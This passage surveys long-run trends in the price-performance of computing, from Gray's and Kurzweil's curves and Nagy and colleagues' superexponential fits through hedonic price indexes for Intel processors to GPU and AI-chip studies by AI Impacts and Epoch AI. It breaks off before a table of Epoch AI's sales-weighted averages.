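Jim Gray, a database researcher at Microsoft, saw three straight lines in similar data. In his Turing Award lecture, *What Next?* (Gray, 1999), he defined performance as operations per second times the number of bits in each operation, and divided it by the price of a system over three years. He found that performance per dollar doubled every seven years between 1890 and 1960, every 2.3 years between 1955 and 1985, and every year after that. He linked the second line to transistors and other separate electronic components, and the third to chips with very large numbers of transistors.

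Gray's data came from Moravec and from two computer engineers, Larry Roberts and Gordon Bell. Gray and Kurzweil almost agree about the second half of the century. If the first bend is placed in 1957, Gray's doubling times imply a 150-million-fold gain from then until 2000, and Kurzweil's formula implies a 220-million-fold gain. But from 1900 to 1957, Gray's rate implies a gain of about 280-fold, while Kurzweil's formula implies more than a millionfold.

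Gray and Nordhaus may disagree partly because Gray's first line spans the break that Nordhaus dates to 1944, and so averages mechanical calculators with vacuum-tube computers. They also chose different machines and measures. They disagree by a factor of about 4,000 over the least reliable part of the record, and the shape of the whole curve depends on that part.

The third line has a problem too, because its one-year doubling time may include software. Later in the lecture, Gray attributes the yearly doubling since 1985 to annual improvements of 60 percent in hardware and 40 percent in software. At 60 percent a year, hardware alone takes about 18 months to double. If the one-year figure includes software, it overstates the growth in what a dollar of hardware could do.

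### Why segments and smooth curves look alike

A short piece of a gently bending curve is nearly straight, so a few straight lines can follow the curve closely. If Kurzweil's formula were exactly right, three straight lines joining its values for 1900, 1957, 1985 and 2000 on a logarithmic chart would differ from the curve by a factor of at most 3.3 in the first stretch, 1.6 in the second and 1.2 in the third. Lines fitted to the data, instead of pinned to the curve at their ends, would be closer still. The threefold uncertainty that Nordhaus found for early machines would hide the difference between the lines and the curve.

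But the two shapes give very different forecasts. If the last of these lines continues after 2000, Kurzweil's curve is 24 times as high as the line by 2023 and more than 50,000 times as high by 2045.

In both readings, growth also only speeds up. Nordhaus found a slow period, which AI Impacts also reports, citing Sandberg and Bostrom. Unless it comes from poor data, this period fits neither Kurzweil's curve nor Gray's lines.

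### Testing for acceleration

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2011) tested these shapes formally in *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology*. They used data Koh and Magee published in 2006 on six measures of progress: information stored per unit of volume, transmission speed, calculations per second, and each of these relative to cost. Five of the six series go back to the nineteenth century. The computing series begin with mechanical calculators and end with machines ranging from personal computers to supercomputers.

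Nagy and colleagues kept only the machines that beat every earlier one, and dropped one faulty entry from 2001. They used these records because Koh and Magee's data have many gaps, and a series of records requires data on only the best machines, while an average would require data on all of them.

Koh and Magee had fitted a straight line to the logarithm of each series:

ln y = α + β × year + error

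This equation assumes a constant growth rate and independent errors. Nagy and colleagues examined the leftover errors and found that both assumptions failed. They therefore allowed the errors to be correlated, with the correlation fading exponentially as the time between them grows. Otherwise, a run of neighbouring points above the line can look like a change in trend when it is one disturbance counted several times.

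They then replaced the straight line with a more flexible family of curves:

y = (1 + λ × (α + β × year))^(1 ÷ λ)

As λ (lambda) approaches zero, this becomes ordinary exponential growth. If λ is positive, growth is slower than exponential, and if it is negative, growth is faster. The doubling time changes by 0.693 × λ years each year. With a λ of −0.05, for example, it would shrink by about 13 days a year, and a doubling time of 3.5 years would reach zero after about a century, when the curve goes to infinity. Under Kurzweil's formula, the doubling time instead shrinks by a constant percentage and never reaches zero.

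λ was negative and statistically significant for all six measures, so Nagy and colleagues rejected growth at a constant rate. Their curve implies a year in which each measure becomes infinite, but those years were too uncertain to be meaningful. Infinite performance is also physically impossible, so a trend of this kind has to break down before then.

The harder task was to tell the faster-than-exponential shapes apart. Nagy and colleagues fitted two more to each series. One was a double exponential, the form that Kurzweil proposes:

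ln y = ζ + e^(η + θ × year)

The other was a pair of straight lines that meet at a date τ (tau), which the data determine:

ln y = α + β × year + γ × (years since τ)

As in Nordhaus's spline, the last term is zero before the break. They compared the fits with the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), where a lower score is better:

BIC = ln(number of data points) × (number of parameters) − 2 × (log-likelihood)

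The log-likelihood measures how well a curve fits, and the first term penalizes complexity. With 30 records, each extra parameter adds 3.4 points to the penalty, so it has to raise the log-likelihood by at least 1.7 to be worthwhile. The simple exponential has four parameters, the power curve and the double exponential have five, and the pair of lines has six.

Compared with the power curve, the pair of lines scored better on five of the six measures and the double exponential scored worse on four. But these differences were far too small to be decisive, and Nagy and colleagues could not reject either the power curve or the pair of lines in favour of the other. They ranked the double exponential third but added that it might still predict best. All the curves lie close together over the years the data cover.

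A separate likelihood ratio test, which checks whether the fit improves by more than extra parameters would produce by chance, favoured two lines over one on all six measures. The standard version of this test tends to overstate the evidence for a break when the break date also comes from the data. However, the negative λ values are also evidence against a single line, and they don't depend on a break.

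Of the proposed shapes, the pair of lines would matter most for thresholds, because it includes a date when the trend changes. Nagy and colleagues declined to treat their dates as technological revolutions. They argued that once an analyst allows one break, there is no reason to expect the second trend to be the last. They also quoted Jurvetson's warning that people can tell whatever story they like by choosing the segments.

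Theory does not show which shape is right either. Nagy and colleagues sketched a model in which an innovation needs many separate parts and arrives only when the last one is ready. The model can produce growth that is slower than exponential, exactly exponential or faster, depending on how long the parts take.

Koh and Magee's computing data come largely from Moravec, so an error in his figures for early machines would affect this test as well as Kurzweil's chart. The storage and transmission series don't have this problem, and they also show growth accelerating. The computing data were published in 2006, so they can't include the slowdown in ordinary processors that began around 2005. The test therefore supports the claim that growth was faster in the late twentieth century than early in the century, but not the claim that it keeps getting faster.

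### Tuomi's critique and Kurzweil's reply

Nagy and colleagues rejected a constant growth rate because growth sped up, whereas Tuomi had rejected it in 2002 because growth was irregular and often slower than people believed. He first set out to show that a loosely quoted doubling time is almost meaningless over long periods. If the number of transistors on a chip doubles every year for forty years, it grows by a factor of 2⁴⁰, or about a trillion. If it doubles every three years, it goes through 13.3 doublings and grows about 10,000-fold, which is smaller by a factor of about 100 million.

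Most charts of Moore's law show a few well-known processors, but Tuomi plotted every Intel microprocessor up to the Pentium III and Celeron. The number of transistors doubled about every 22 months in the first decade, every 33 months after the 80386 appeared, and every 54 months across the Pentium, Pentium Pro and Pentium II families. The count then jumped because Intel moved memory onto the same piece of silicon as the processor. A Celeron released in June 1998 had 7.5 million transistors, and a version released a few months later had 19 million because it included memory. In a transistor count, this added memory looks like rapid progress in processors.

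Tuomi is right that the rate was not constant, but the average in his figures is close to Moore's prediction, despite his conclusion that the law "never was valid". Intel's first microprocessor had 2,250 transistors in 1971, and the Pentium 4 had 42 million in 2000. The count therefore doubled 14.2 times in 29 years, or once every 2.04 years on average. Moore predicted two years in 1975. Doubling every 18 months, the popular version of the law, would have put about 1.5 billion transistors on the Pentium 4.

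He also pointed out that a chip can be dated by its release or by its peak sales. The 16-kilobit memory chip came on the market in 1976 but sold in its largest numbers around 1983. If the trend doubles every two years, moving the chip by seven years changes its position relative to the trend by a factor of about eleven. Choosing between such dates can therefore make an irregular series look straight.

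For prices, Tuomi used economists' studies of what buyers paid, adjusted for changes in quality. Those available in the early 1990s mostly showed computer prices falling by 20 to 30 percent a year, which he converted to halving every 45 or 32 months. He mistakenly used the formula for a rise of 20 or 30 percent. A fall of 20 percent a year halves the price in 37 months, and a fall of 30 percent in 23. The error makes the popular 18-month figure look further from the evidence than it was. His later data partly support Kurzweil. Quality-adjusted prices of desktop computers fell by 18 percent a year from 1976 to 1989, by 34 percent a year from 1989 to 1994 and by 41 percent a year from 1994 to 1999. The decline accelerated markedly, although even at the last rate prices take 16 months to halve.

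Tuomi followed this with a second critique in 2003. *Technological Acceleration*, a press release (Emerson, 2003), announced that Tuomi and Kurzweil would debate the law of accelerating returns at a conference at Stanford. In his written reply, Kurzweil compared a computer he had used at MIT in 1967, which ran at a quarter of a MIPS and cost several million dollars, with one he had recently bought, which ran at 1,000 MIPS and cost $2,000. He wrote that neither machine could have existed if Tuomi were right, and he accused Tuomi of trying to prove that progress was linear. He did not address Tuomi's points about dates and samples.

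The two computers show that the total gain was enormous, which Tuomi had not denied. If the first cost $3 million and Kurzweil bought the second in 2003, MIPS per dollar rose about six-million-fold in 36 years, doubling every 1.6 years on average, or somewhat faster after adjusting for inflation. Two points aren't enough to show whether the rate in between was constant, rising or irregular, but the average suggests that a one-year doubling time could have applied to only part of the period.

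In *Exponential and non-exponential trends in information technology*, a survey for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Muehlhauser and Rieber concluded that Tuomi and Kurzweil were using "exponential" in different senses. Tuomi meant growth at a single constant rate, and Kurzweil meant, very loosely, growth that multiplies over time. This explains much of the dispute. Kurzweil also denies that growth is exponential in Tuomi's strict sense, since his own curve bends. But they still disagree about why the rate changes. Kurzweil thinks it rises according to a law, while Tuomi thinks it varies with demand, competition and the design problems of the time. One of Tuomi's examples is the slump of the mid-1980s. After a boom in 1983, chip makers had far more capacity than buyers wanted, and the speed of Intel's fastest processors, measured in MIPS, did not increase for about three and a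 half years after 1982.

### Trends that slowed

Kurzweil wrote in 2005 that "every aspect" of information technology was growing exponentially. Muehlhauser and Rieber collected counterexamples. The clearest is clock speed, the number of steps a processor takes per second, which stopped growing exponentially in 2004. Kurzweil's 2005 book used an industry forecast to project clock speeds to 2016, but actual speeds fell well short. The number of transistors per chip, however, kept growing exponentially.

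Growth in memory capacity slowed more gradually. For twenty years, manufacturers quadrupled the capacity of chips of DRAM, the main type of computer memory, every three years, which is equivalent to doubling it every 1.5 years. From 1998 they doubled it every two years, and between 2006 and 2010 they doubled it only once. Growth in DRAM capacity per dollar slowed as well. The price of SRAM, a faster kind of memory that processors use for data they need immediately, fell steeply in the 1980s and more slowly afterwards.

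The cost of storing a gigabyte on a hard disk had fallen exponentially for about thirty years when floods in Thailand destroyed several disk factories in October 2011. Prices rose, then stayed fairly flat for the next few years. Some companies had planned their services around the expected fall and struggled to offer them at the prices they had promised.

Computations per dollar, however, were still growing exponentially in the data that Muehlhauser and Rieber extended to 2014. This is partly because the measure counts the computations of every core, whether or not a program can use them, so engineers could keep raising it by adding cores after clock speeds stalled. The switch to multiple cores gives some support to Kurzweil's idea that new methods replace exhausted ones, but the idea doesn't guarantee that a replacement will arrive on time or improve as quickly. Muehlhauser and Rieber expected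 trouble from "dark silicon", the part of a chip that has to stay switched off because running the whole chip at once would use too much power.

### A thousandfold by 2030?

*Super-Exponential versus Exponential Growth in Compute Price-Performance* (2023), a post on the forum LessWrong, uses Kurzweil's curve to challenge more cautious forecasts. It argues that recent studies find doubling times of two to three years because they cover too short a period. Each technology improves slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again, so a study that covers only graphics processors will include the slowdown of one technology but miss the arrival of the next. The post estimates that the long-run doubling time was 0.93 years in 2023 and falling. On this view, a dollar would buy closer to 1,000 times as much computation in 2030 as in 2023, compared with about 10 times under an ordinary exponential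 forecast.

A doubling time of 0.93 years, held constant for seven years, gives a gain of 184-fold rather than 1,000-fold. If the doubling time also shrinks as fast as in Kurzweil's formula, the gain is about 230-fold. Reaching 1,000-fold in seven years would take an average doubling time of 0.7 years, which the formula does not reach until the 2040s. When a reader asked how the curve could produce a 1,000-fold gain, the author explained that the equation was an "eyeballed" fit to Kurzweil's own curve and that 1,000 was a rough reading of the chart. The author's guess at a lower limit, two orders of magnitude, is closer to the calculated gains.

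The post's starting point, that the trend is essentially intact, is also doubtful. The post adds one new machine to the chart, AMD's RX 7600 graphics card, which costs $270 and performs about 21 trillion operations per second, or 8 × 10¹³ per $1,000. Kurzweil's published formula reaches that level in 2016 and is about 130 times higher by 2023. *Halfway to the Singularity*, a newsletter essay, reports that Kurzweil's own later data fell two orders of magnitude short of the 10¹⁶ he had projected for 2023. A curve drawn by eye can be adjusted to pass through the new point, but it is then no longer Kurzweil's 2005 forecast.

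According to the post, ten-year forecasts based on an exponential trend would always have predicted too little progress over the past century. We can test this with Nordhaus's figures by using each decade's rate, starting from 1945, to predict the next decade's. Forecasts made in 1955, 1965 and 1975 would all have predicted too much progress. The 1975 forecast would have been a 38-fold fall in cost, and the actual fall was 9-fold. Only the 1985 forecast would have been much too low, at 9-fold against an actual 1,700-fold. The 1995 forecast would again have been slightly too high. Some of these errors are within the uncertainty of the data, but they are not consistently on the low side.

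Number formats add more confusion. The post describes the AMD card's speed as single-precision, which means 32-bit numbers, but its table of chips labels nearly the same figure as 8-bit. The table also lists Nvidia's RTX 4090 card at 83 trillion 8-bit operations per second. A commenter pointed out that this is the card's speed for general arithmetic with longer numbers, and that its specialized units can do 661 trillion 8-bit operations per second. The second figure is about eight times the first. A factor of two comes from using 8-bit instead of 16-bit numbers, and a factor of four from counting the specialized units instead of the general ones. An eightfold difference is three doublings, or nearly three years of growth at the post's rate. The same commenter suspected that the figure for Nvidia's H100 assumed a shortcut that skips half of the numbers in a calculation.

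Other commenters raised physical limits. Transistors can't be smaller than atoms, and erasing one bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy:

minimum energy = k × T × ln 2

where k is Boltzmann's constant and T the absolute temperature. At room temperature this is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. A commenter estimated that a practical device would need more than 100 kT, about 150 times the minimum, to avoid errors from heat. Such limits imply that growth must eventually slow, but by themselves they don't reveal whether it will do so before 2030.

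The author answered that price-performance can also improve when chips become cheaper. Reports at the time put Nvidia's margin on its H100 at 80 to 90 percent of the sale price, so selling it at cost would multiply its performance per dollar by five to ten. But that gain could happen only once, and another commenter noted that AMD, which made the card in the post, had almost no profit to give up. In 2023 its operating income was $0.4 billion on revenue of $23 billion.

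The most direct evidence in the discussion came from a former chip designer, who looked at how long each successive hundredfold gain in performance per dollar had taken. The first, starting in 1997, took six years, the second took nine, and the third, which ended with the same AMD card, took eleven. The doubling time had therefore lengthened from 0.9 years to 1.4 and then 1.7, whereas the post's curve requires it to shorten.

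Epoch AI's series for AI chips rose about 2.5-fold between early 2023 and the end of 2025, which is so far much closer to the cautious forecast. Steady growth toward a 10-fold gain over seven years would produce the same rise in that time, while the post's 0.93-year doubling time would produce almost 8-fold and steady growth toward 1,000-fold about 15-fold. However, Epoch AI averages over all the AI chips sold and adjusts for the length of the numbers they process, while the post uses a single consumer card, so the best chip on the market could have improved faster than the average.

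## Official price indexes for computers and chips

The price of computing falls much more slowly in official statistics than in Nordhaus's estimates. Adjusted for general inflation, the US government's price index for computers and peripherals fell 17.8 percent a year between 1990 and 2004. Nordhaus found that the cost of a computation fell 57.5 percent a year between 1990 and 2002, a logarithmic rate equal to an ordinary fall of 44 percent a year. At these rates, the cost of a computation halves in 1.2 years and the official index in nearly four, so after twelve years the two differ by a factor of about 100.

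Statisticians need price indexes to convert spending into real output. If businesses spend the same amount on computers two years in a row but get better machines in the second, the economy has produced more, and statisticians use the index to calculate how much more. They therefore want to track the price of a computer of constant quality, which is hard when manufacturers keep replacing their models.

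### Matched models and hedonic regression

The simplest solution is a matched-model index, which compares the prices of identical products in two periods and averages the changes. Suppose that a manufacturer sells two computers each year:

| | Speed | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Year 1, basic model | 100 | $400 |
| Year 1, fast model | 200 | $600 |
| Year 2, basic model | 200 | $400 |
| Year 2, fast model | 400 | $600 |

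No computer is on sale in both years, so there are no prices for a matched-model index to use. If the manufacturer kept selling the old fast model and cut its price from $600 to $400, to match the new basic model of the same speed, the index would fall by a third. If the old model stayed at $600, the index would show no change, although buyers could now get the same speed for $400.

Hedonic regression uses all four computers to estimate how price depends on features:

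ln(price) = a + b × ln(speed) + d × (1 in year 2, 0 in year 1)

In both years the fast model has twice the speed of the basic one and costs 1.5 times as much, so b = ln 1.5 ÷ ln 2 = 0.585. The last term, called a time dummy, measures the change in price at a given speed. A computer with a speed of 200 costs $600 in year 1 and $400 in year 2, so d = ln(400 ÷ 600) = −0.405, and the quality-adjusted price falls by 33 percent. Real regressions cover many more machines and features, and never fit the data exactly.

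In this example, the cost per unit of speed fell by 50 percent, more than the hedonic index did. The index fell less because it values extra speed at what buyers pay for it, and they pay only 1.5 times as much for twice the speed. If they paid three times as much, b would be greater than 1 and the index would fall faster than the cost per unit of speed. A hedonic index is therefore not a measure of price-performance.

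Nordhaus traces the economics of computers to a 1967 study by Gregory Chow. It estimated how computer prices changed between 1955 and 1965, using multiplication time, memory size and access time (how long a machine takes to reach its stored data) to measure quality. Early studies found that computer prices fell 15 to 30 percent a year, and more recent ones found falls of 25 to 45 percent.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Quality-Adjusting Computer Prices in the Producer Price Index* describes the variant that the US government adopted for its producer price index, which has no time dummy. Statisticians ran the regression on prices from a single period to estimate the value of each feature. When a new model replaced an old one, they subtracted the value of the added features from the change in price.

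### Why the official index fell more slowly

Nordhaus offers two explanations for the gap. One is that official indexes measure the price of a computer's components, while his index measures the price of the tasks it performs. A regression the Bureau designed for desktop computers in 1999 included clock speed, memory, disk size and extras such as a fax modem or speakers, but no test of how fast the computer ran real programs. If a new chip did more work at the same clock speed, the regression could miss the improvement.

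The other explanation is that much of a computer's price pays for things other than computation. In Nordhaus's Dell example, the processor accounted for $218 of the $809 price, and the rest paid for things such as disk drives, software, assembly and the case. He estimates that if computation made up all of a computer's price in 1965 but a quarter in 2005, leaving out the rest would make his measure fall by 48 percent a year instead of 45.

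Three percentage points seem small beside the gap, but they describe the effect on Nordhaus's index, which treats the other parts only as a cost. The official index also counts them as part of the product, so their prices can slow its fall much more. If the processor makes up 27 percent of a computer's value and falls in price by 57.5 percent a year, while everything else falls by 3 percent, the average fall is 0.27 × 57.5 + 0.73 × 3, or about 18 percent. In reality disks and memory also became cheaper quickly, so this can't be the whole explanation. But other indexes in Nordhaus's comparison suggest that it matters a great deal:

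| Price index, after general inflation | Period | Fall per year |
|---|---|---|
| Official, computers and peripherals | 1990–2004 | 17.8% |
| Official, personal computers | 1990–2004 | 28.6% |
| Paul Chwelos, desktop computers | 1990–98 | 37.2% |
| Official, semiconductors | 1990–2004 | 50.5% |
| Nordhaus, cost of computation | 1990–2002 | 57.5% |

The official index for semiconductors, which leaves out cases and printers, fell almost as fast as Nordhaus's. Chwelos measured performance directly but also valued other features buyers wanted, such as compatibility and network connections, and got a result in between.

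Nordhaus's index better measures how much computation a dollar buys. It would be poorly suited to calculating real output, because using it that way would assume that the case and the disk drive had improved as fast as the processor.

The same difference lies behind part of Kurzweil's dispute with Tuomi, who relied on quality-adjusted prices. Tuomi cited price falls of 20 to 30 percent a year. Over the 36 years between Kurzweil's two computers, those would compound to a gain of between 3,000-fold and 400,000-fold. The actual rise in MIPS per dollar was far larger, so Kurzweil had a point on that measure.

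But hedonic indexes are meant to measure what the improvement is worth to buyers, who do not value a computer in proportion to its MIPS. The economist Kenneth Flamm (2021) adds in *Measuring Moore's Law* that the value of each feature changes as people run different software. Economists can update the weights by re-estimating the regression for each period, whereas using a fixed benchmark means assuming that everyone keeps running the same mix of programs.

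### The dispute over Intel's prices

Economists disagree about price trends even for a single product, the desktop processor. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' official microprocessor price index fell 48 percent a year from 2000 to 2004 but only 6 percent a year from 2009 to 2013. Flamm reports that it fell about 1 percent in the year to January 2015. The Bureau stopped publishing the index that spring, apparently to protect confidential data.

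Byrne, Oliner and Sichel (2017) blamed the matched-model method for most of this slowdown in *How Fast Are Semiconductor Prices Falling?*. Within a year of launch, Intel cut the list prices of all the desktop processors it introduced in 2000 and 2001, but of only about 20 percent of those it introduced from 2010 to 2012. Either Intel kept charging the same for ageing chips, or it gave discounts that did not appear in its price lists. In both cases, a matched-model index would miss the improvement in new chips, as with the old $600 computer in the example.

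Intel's desktop processors showed signs of such improvement. Their average launch price fell 11 percent a year from 2000 to 2013, and their performance on SPEC benchmarks rose 29 percent a year from 2004 to 2013.

Byrne and colleagues therefore ran hedonic regressions on pairs of neighbouring years, using each processor's SPEC score as the only measure of quality. They included list prices only from a chip's first four quarters on sale, when hidden discounts seemed least likely to distort the trend. On the resulting index, prices kept falling by more than 40 percent a year. The table compares this index with the official one and two of their alternatives.

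| Method | 2000–04 | 2004–09 | 2009–13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official matched-model index | −48% | −26% | −6% |
| SPEC score, first four quarters | −42% | −46% | −42% |
| SPEC score, all list prices | −40% | −42% | −27% |
| Technical features, first four quarters | −41% | −18% | −14% |

The last row replaces the SPEC score with features such as clock speed, number of cores and power use. Byrne and colleagues distrust it because it implies that processors did not improve between 2010 and 2013, although benchmark scores rose. The regression seemed to reflect clock speeds, which had stalled.

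Flamm's index uses the prices of all of Intel's desktop processors for as long as they stayed on the list, along with a dozen features of each chip. These include its design family, which can capture improvements that clock speed does not reflect. The index fell 50 percent a year from the end of 2001 to April 2004 and 35 percent a year from 2006 to the start of 2009. The decline slowed after each of these periods, and from November 2010 to July 2014 it was only 3.5 percent a year.

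Flamm argues that controlling for a benchmark score is not enough, because features such as extra memory or built-in graphics affect what a chip costs to make and what buyers will pay, even when the score stays the same. Leaving these features out can badly distort the estimated price change. In Flamm's simulation, the true price fell by $10, but a regression that controlled only for speed estimated a fall of $75.

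### Which choice drives the result

Two economists at the Bureau, Sawyer and So (2018), in *A new approach for quality-adjusting PPI microprocessors*, tested this on Intel's data for 2009 to 2013. They kept the restriction to early prices and changed only the measures of quality. With the SPEC "speed" score alone, prices fell 45 percent a year, close to the original finding. With the "rate" score, which gives more credit for multiple cores, they fell 30 percent. With both scores and seven technical features, they fell 9 percent. (Byrne and colleagues had reported that the two SPEC scores gave very similar results, so the studies conflict on this point.)

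Three Intel chips show why the choice matters so much. The i3-6100, i7-4790K and i7-5960X all have speed scores between 71 and 73, so differences in speed can't explain why they cost $117, $339 and $999. The more expensive chips have more cores (two, four and eight, respectively) and higher rate scores (132, 183 and 328).

The speed-only regression also yields a very high estimate of the price of speed. Its b is about 2.9, so a chip with a 10 percent higher score costs about 32 percent more. Much of that premium is probably for other features that faster chips tend to have. But if every chip became 10 percent faster at an unchanged price, quality-adjusted prices would fall 24 percent according to the regression.

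Sawyer and So ran all 512 regressions possible with their nine variables. On average, the regressions estimated that prices fell 14 percent a year, and the one using only speed estimated the largest fall. These results are weaker evidence than they seem, because the regressions share most of their variables and could share the same faults. The regression with all nine variables implies that a higher speed score lowers a chip's price, other things being equal. Flamm warns that such odd weights are common when features change together, but they need not distort the estimated change in price over time.

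A simpler check, without regression, is to compare benchmark scores of chips in the same price range over time. Adams and Sawyer (2024), in *Hedonic Price Indexes under Static Pricing*, report average scores for Intel processors on PassMark, another benchmark. For processors costing $200 to $299, the average rose from 3,484 in early 2009 to 11,221 in late 2019, or about 11 percent a year. Those costing $300 to $399 improved at the same rate. Performance per dollar, before adjusting for inflation, thus doubled about every 6.4 years. A 42 percent annual fall in the cost of performance would mean doubling every 1.3 years, much faster than this average, although progress may have been faster early in the decade.

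Hidden discounts are harder to rule out. Flamm compared list prices with online retail prices for 163 Intel processors between 2000 and 2010 and found no change in the relationship after 2006. Byrne and colleagues point out that large computer makers may get discounts that retail prices do not reveal, and nobody outside Intel has the figures. But to explain the slowdown after 2010, these discounts would have had to keep growing while Intel was trying to raise its profit margins.

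Flamm found that memory chip prices, which do not depend on Intel's lists, also fell more slowly from 2011 to 2016, generally at half their earlier rate or less. The evidence suggests that the slowdown was real, but the official index probably exaggerated it.

### The official method since 2018

In January 2018 the Bureau began using a hedonic model for desktop processors in its semiconductor index. The model always includes a time dummy and the PassMark score. To choose the other variables, statisticians estimate candidate models on part of the data and test how well they predict the remaining prices. They repeat the selection every quarter so that the variables can change as the chips do. The data include only processors introduced within about the past 15 months.

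Applied to earlier data, the method shows prices falling about 11 percent a year from early 2009 to the third quarter of 2017. If the old microprocessor index had used this method, it would have fallen a total of 39 percent between 2009 and early 2015, instead of 31 percent. Sawyer and So expected that the difference would have been larger if they had also adjusted the prices of laptop and server processors. The Bureau later extended hedonic adjustment to servers.

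New models now account for almost all of the price change. Between the third and fourth quarters of 2017, Intel withdrew 13 desktop processors, introduced 12 and left the prices of the other 79 unchanged. A strict matched-model index would have shown no change, while Adams and Sawyer's four hedonic formulas gave falls of 1.7 to 2.1 percent. In simulations based on Intel's data, the simple time-dummy method that the Bureau uses was usually the most accurate for small samples.

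Quarterly estimates can also show no fall in prices. In examples on its website, the Bureau of Labor Statistics estimated that prices had risen 0.71 percent for desktop processors and had not changed for server processors.

### From prices to productivity

Real output is spending divided by a price index, and labour productivity is real output per hour worked. Suppose chip makers' sales revenue and working hours don't change from one year to the next. Their measured productivity rises 6 percent if the price index falls 6 percent, but 72 percent if a different index for the same chips falls 42 percent.

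The effect on the whole economy is much smaller. Most chips go into other products, so they do not count separately in gross domestic product (GDP). If chip prices fell faster than the official index shows, chip makers produced more than the statistics show, but computer makers also used more chips as inputs. The correction mostly moves productivity from one industry to the other. Byrne and colleagues calculate that using their index would leave real GDP growth almost unchanged, because net exports of chips are small.

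Finished computers count directly in GDP, so if a country spends 1 percent of GDP on computers made at home, and their price index falls 20 percentage points a year too slowly, measured economic growth will be about 0.2 points too low. The error also affects estimates of what computers contribute to growth as equipment, because economists use the same index to measure how fast the stock of computers grows. If computers earn 0.5 percent of all income, understating the growth of the stock by 20 points a year would understate their contribution by 0.1 points a year. That is small relative to the growth of the whole economy, but large relative to the 0.16 points that Oliner and Sichel attributed to computers between 1970 and 1992.

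Prices reflect profit margins as well as technology. This makes it harder to interpret the 1990s, when chip prices fell especially fast and a period of stronger productivity growth began. *Why Are Semiconductor Price Indexes Falling So Fast?*, a paper from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis, raises the possibility that changes in Intel's margins contributed to the fall. If margins shrink, prices fall faster than the cost of making a chip of a given quality, and economists who infer technical progress from prices will overestimate it. Rising margins have the opposite effect, so Intel's effort to raise them after 2010 may have made progress in processors look slower than it was.

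## Graphics processors and AI chips since 2006

Most AI work runs on graphics processors or chips descended from them, so the slowdown in desktop processors did little to hold it back. It is less clear how fast these chips improved. Published doubling times for their price-performance range from about one and a half years to five, which over fifteen years is the difference between a thousandfold gain and an eightfold one. The studies cover many of the same chips, so much of the spread must come from how researchers measured price-performance.

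### The first estimates

In 2017 AI Impacts checked whether computing was still getting cheaper at its usual pace, which it estimated at tenfold every four years over the previous 25 years. Graphics processors offered the cheapest computation it found, well ahead of ordinary processors, supercomputers and rented cloud machines. Based on launch prices and manufacturers' published theoretical peak speeds, the price-performance of the best graphics processors improved tenfold every 10 to 16 years between 2011 and 2017, which means it doubled every 3.0 to 4.8 years.

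To check this, AI Impacts used archived copies of PassMark's list of the most cost-effective graphics processors, which gives measured performance and prices at the time. Performance per dollar near the top of the list doubled every 3.7 years, or grew tenfold in 12 years. The two methods agree well, but AI Impacts warned that its researchers had found many of their errors because a result looked unbelievable, so any remaining errors would tend to favour results they already believed.

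AI Impacts' *2019 recent trends in GPU price per FLOPS* (2020), written mainly by Asya Bergal, compared launch prices with 38,138 retail prices for 352 graphics processors. It measured performance with 32-bit numbers, the usual format for graphics. At launch prices, the cost of the cheapest computation fell 17 percent a year, or by a factor of ten in about 12.5 years. At retail prices, it fell 13 percent a year, or by a factor of ten in 17 years. Little of the difference is due to cryptocurrency miners, who pushed up retail prices in 2017, because the retail trend up to 2016 was almost as slow. The trends differ partly because the retail data began later. The cheapest computation in 2011 also already cost somewhat less at retail prices than at launch prices, so its retail cost had less room to fall.

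Later work usually gives Bergal's estimate as a doubling time of 4.4 years, or a tenfold improvement in 14.7 years, as Epoch AI did in 2022. Neither number is in the original, but 14.7 is about midway between 12.5 and 17.

The trend depended more on the type of calculation than on the price used. For 16-bit numbers, which are accurate enough for most AI work, price-performance took 10 years to improve tenfold at retail prices. For 16-bit "fused multiply-adds", which multiply two numbers and add a third in one step, it took about 5 years. Doubling times ranged from 1.5 to 5 years within a single study of one family of chips. Bergal suspected that the faster trends were partly catch-up, as designers gave more of each chip's area to short numbers, rather than more basic technical progress.

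### 470 graphics processors

Epoch AI's 2022 study merged two existing lists into one of 470 graphics processors from Nvidia, AMD and Intel, released between 2006 and 2021. It left out older ones because they could do little besides graphics and their makers rarely published speeds. Log-linear fits to performance per dollar gave these results, all for 32-bit numbers except the last:

| Sample | Chips | Doubling time | 95 percent interval |
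|---|---|---|---|
| All | 470 | 2.46 years | 2.24–2.72 |
| Best performance per dollar each month | 57 | 2.95 years | 2.54–3.52 |
| Used in machine learning | 26 | 2.07 years | 1.54–3.13 |
| All with a published 16-bit speed | 91 | 2.30 years | 1.69–3.62 |

The best chips improved more slowly than the average one, although the confidence intervals overlap and the difference is only borderline statistically significant. AI Impacts had also tracked the cheapest computation available, which probably explains part of its slower trend. This can't explain the whole gap, because the best chips in Epoch AI's data still improved tenfold in only 9.8 years.

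The machine-learning sample began with 75 papers describing important AI models. These papers used 42 graphics processors, and Epoch AI had prices for 26. The trend for those 26 is the steepest in the table, but Epoch AI doubted that the hardware had improved so quickly. As laboratories' budgets grew, researchers switched from middling chips to the best available, so the trend reflects that switch as well as improvements in hardware. Epoch AI settled on a doubling time of 2.5 years, which Cotra had also assumed, and judged anything below two years or above three implausible.

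"Best" can also mean fastest at any price. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) covers 102 data-centre chips that Nvidia released from 2007 to 2025. (Flamm, who also built the index of Intel's prices, is a co-author.) Each year's fastest chips gained raw speed more quickly than the range as a whole, but their launch prices also rose faster, by 22.7 percent a year against 14.8 percent. Their performance per dollar therefore grew two or three percentage points a year more slowly.

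### An average of everything sold

In these studies, a chip that sold a few thousand units counts as much as one that sold a million. Epoch AI's series for 2023–25 instead weights its 24 chips by sales, dividing the total performance sold each quarter by the total spent on it. Most chips have one price throughout the series, but the price of Nvidia's H100, the leading AI chip of 2023, falls from $30,000 that year to $26,000 in 2025.

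Average performance per dollar, weighted by spending, can rise quickly even if no chip changes. In the last quarter of 2024, buyers spent $19.6 billion on the H100 and the similar H200, and $7.7 billion on the newer GB200, which offered nearly twice as much performance per dollar. The next quarter, they spent $8.7 billion on the H100 and H200 and $19.8 billion on the GB200. The average for these chips rose by about a third in three months, almost entirely because buyers had switched to the GB200.

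The table gives the average for all 24 chips, calculated from Epoch AI's figures and scaled so that an H100 at its 2025 price equals 1. The last column gives the share of spending that went to the GB200 and GB300, both from Nvidia's Blackwell generation.

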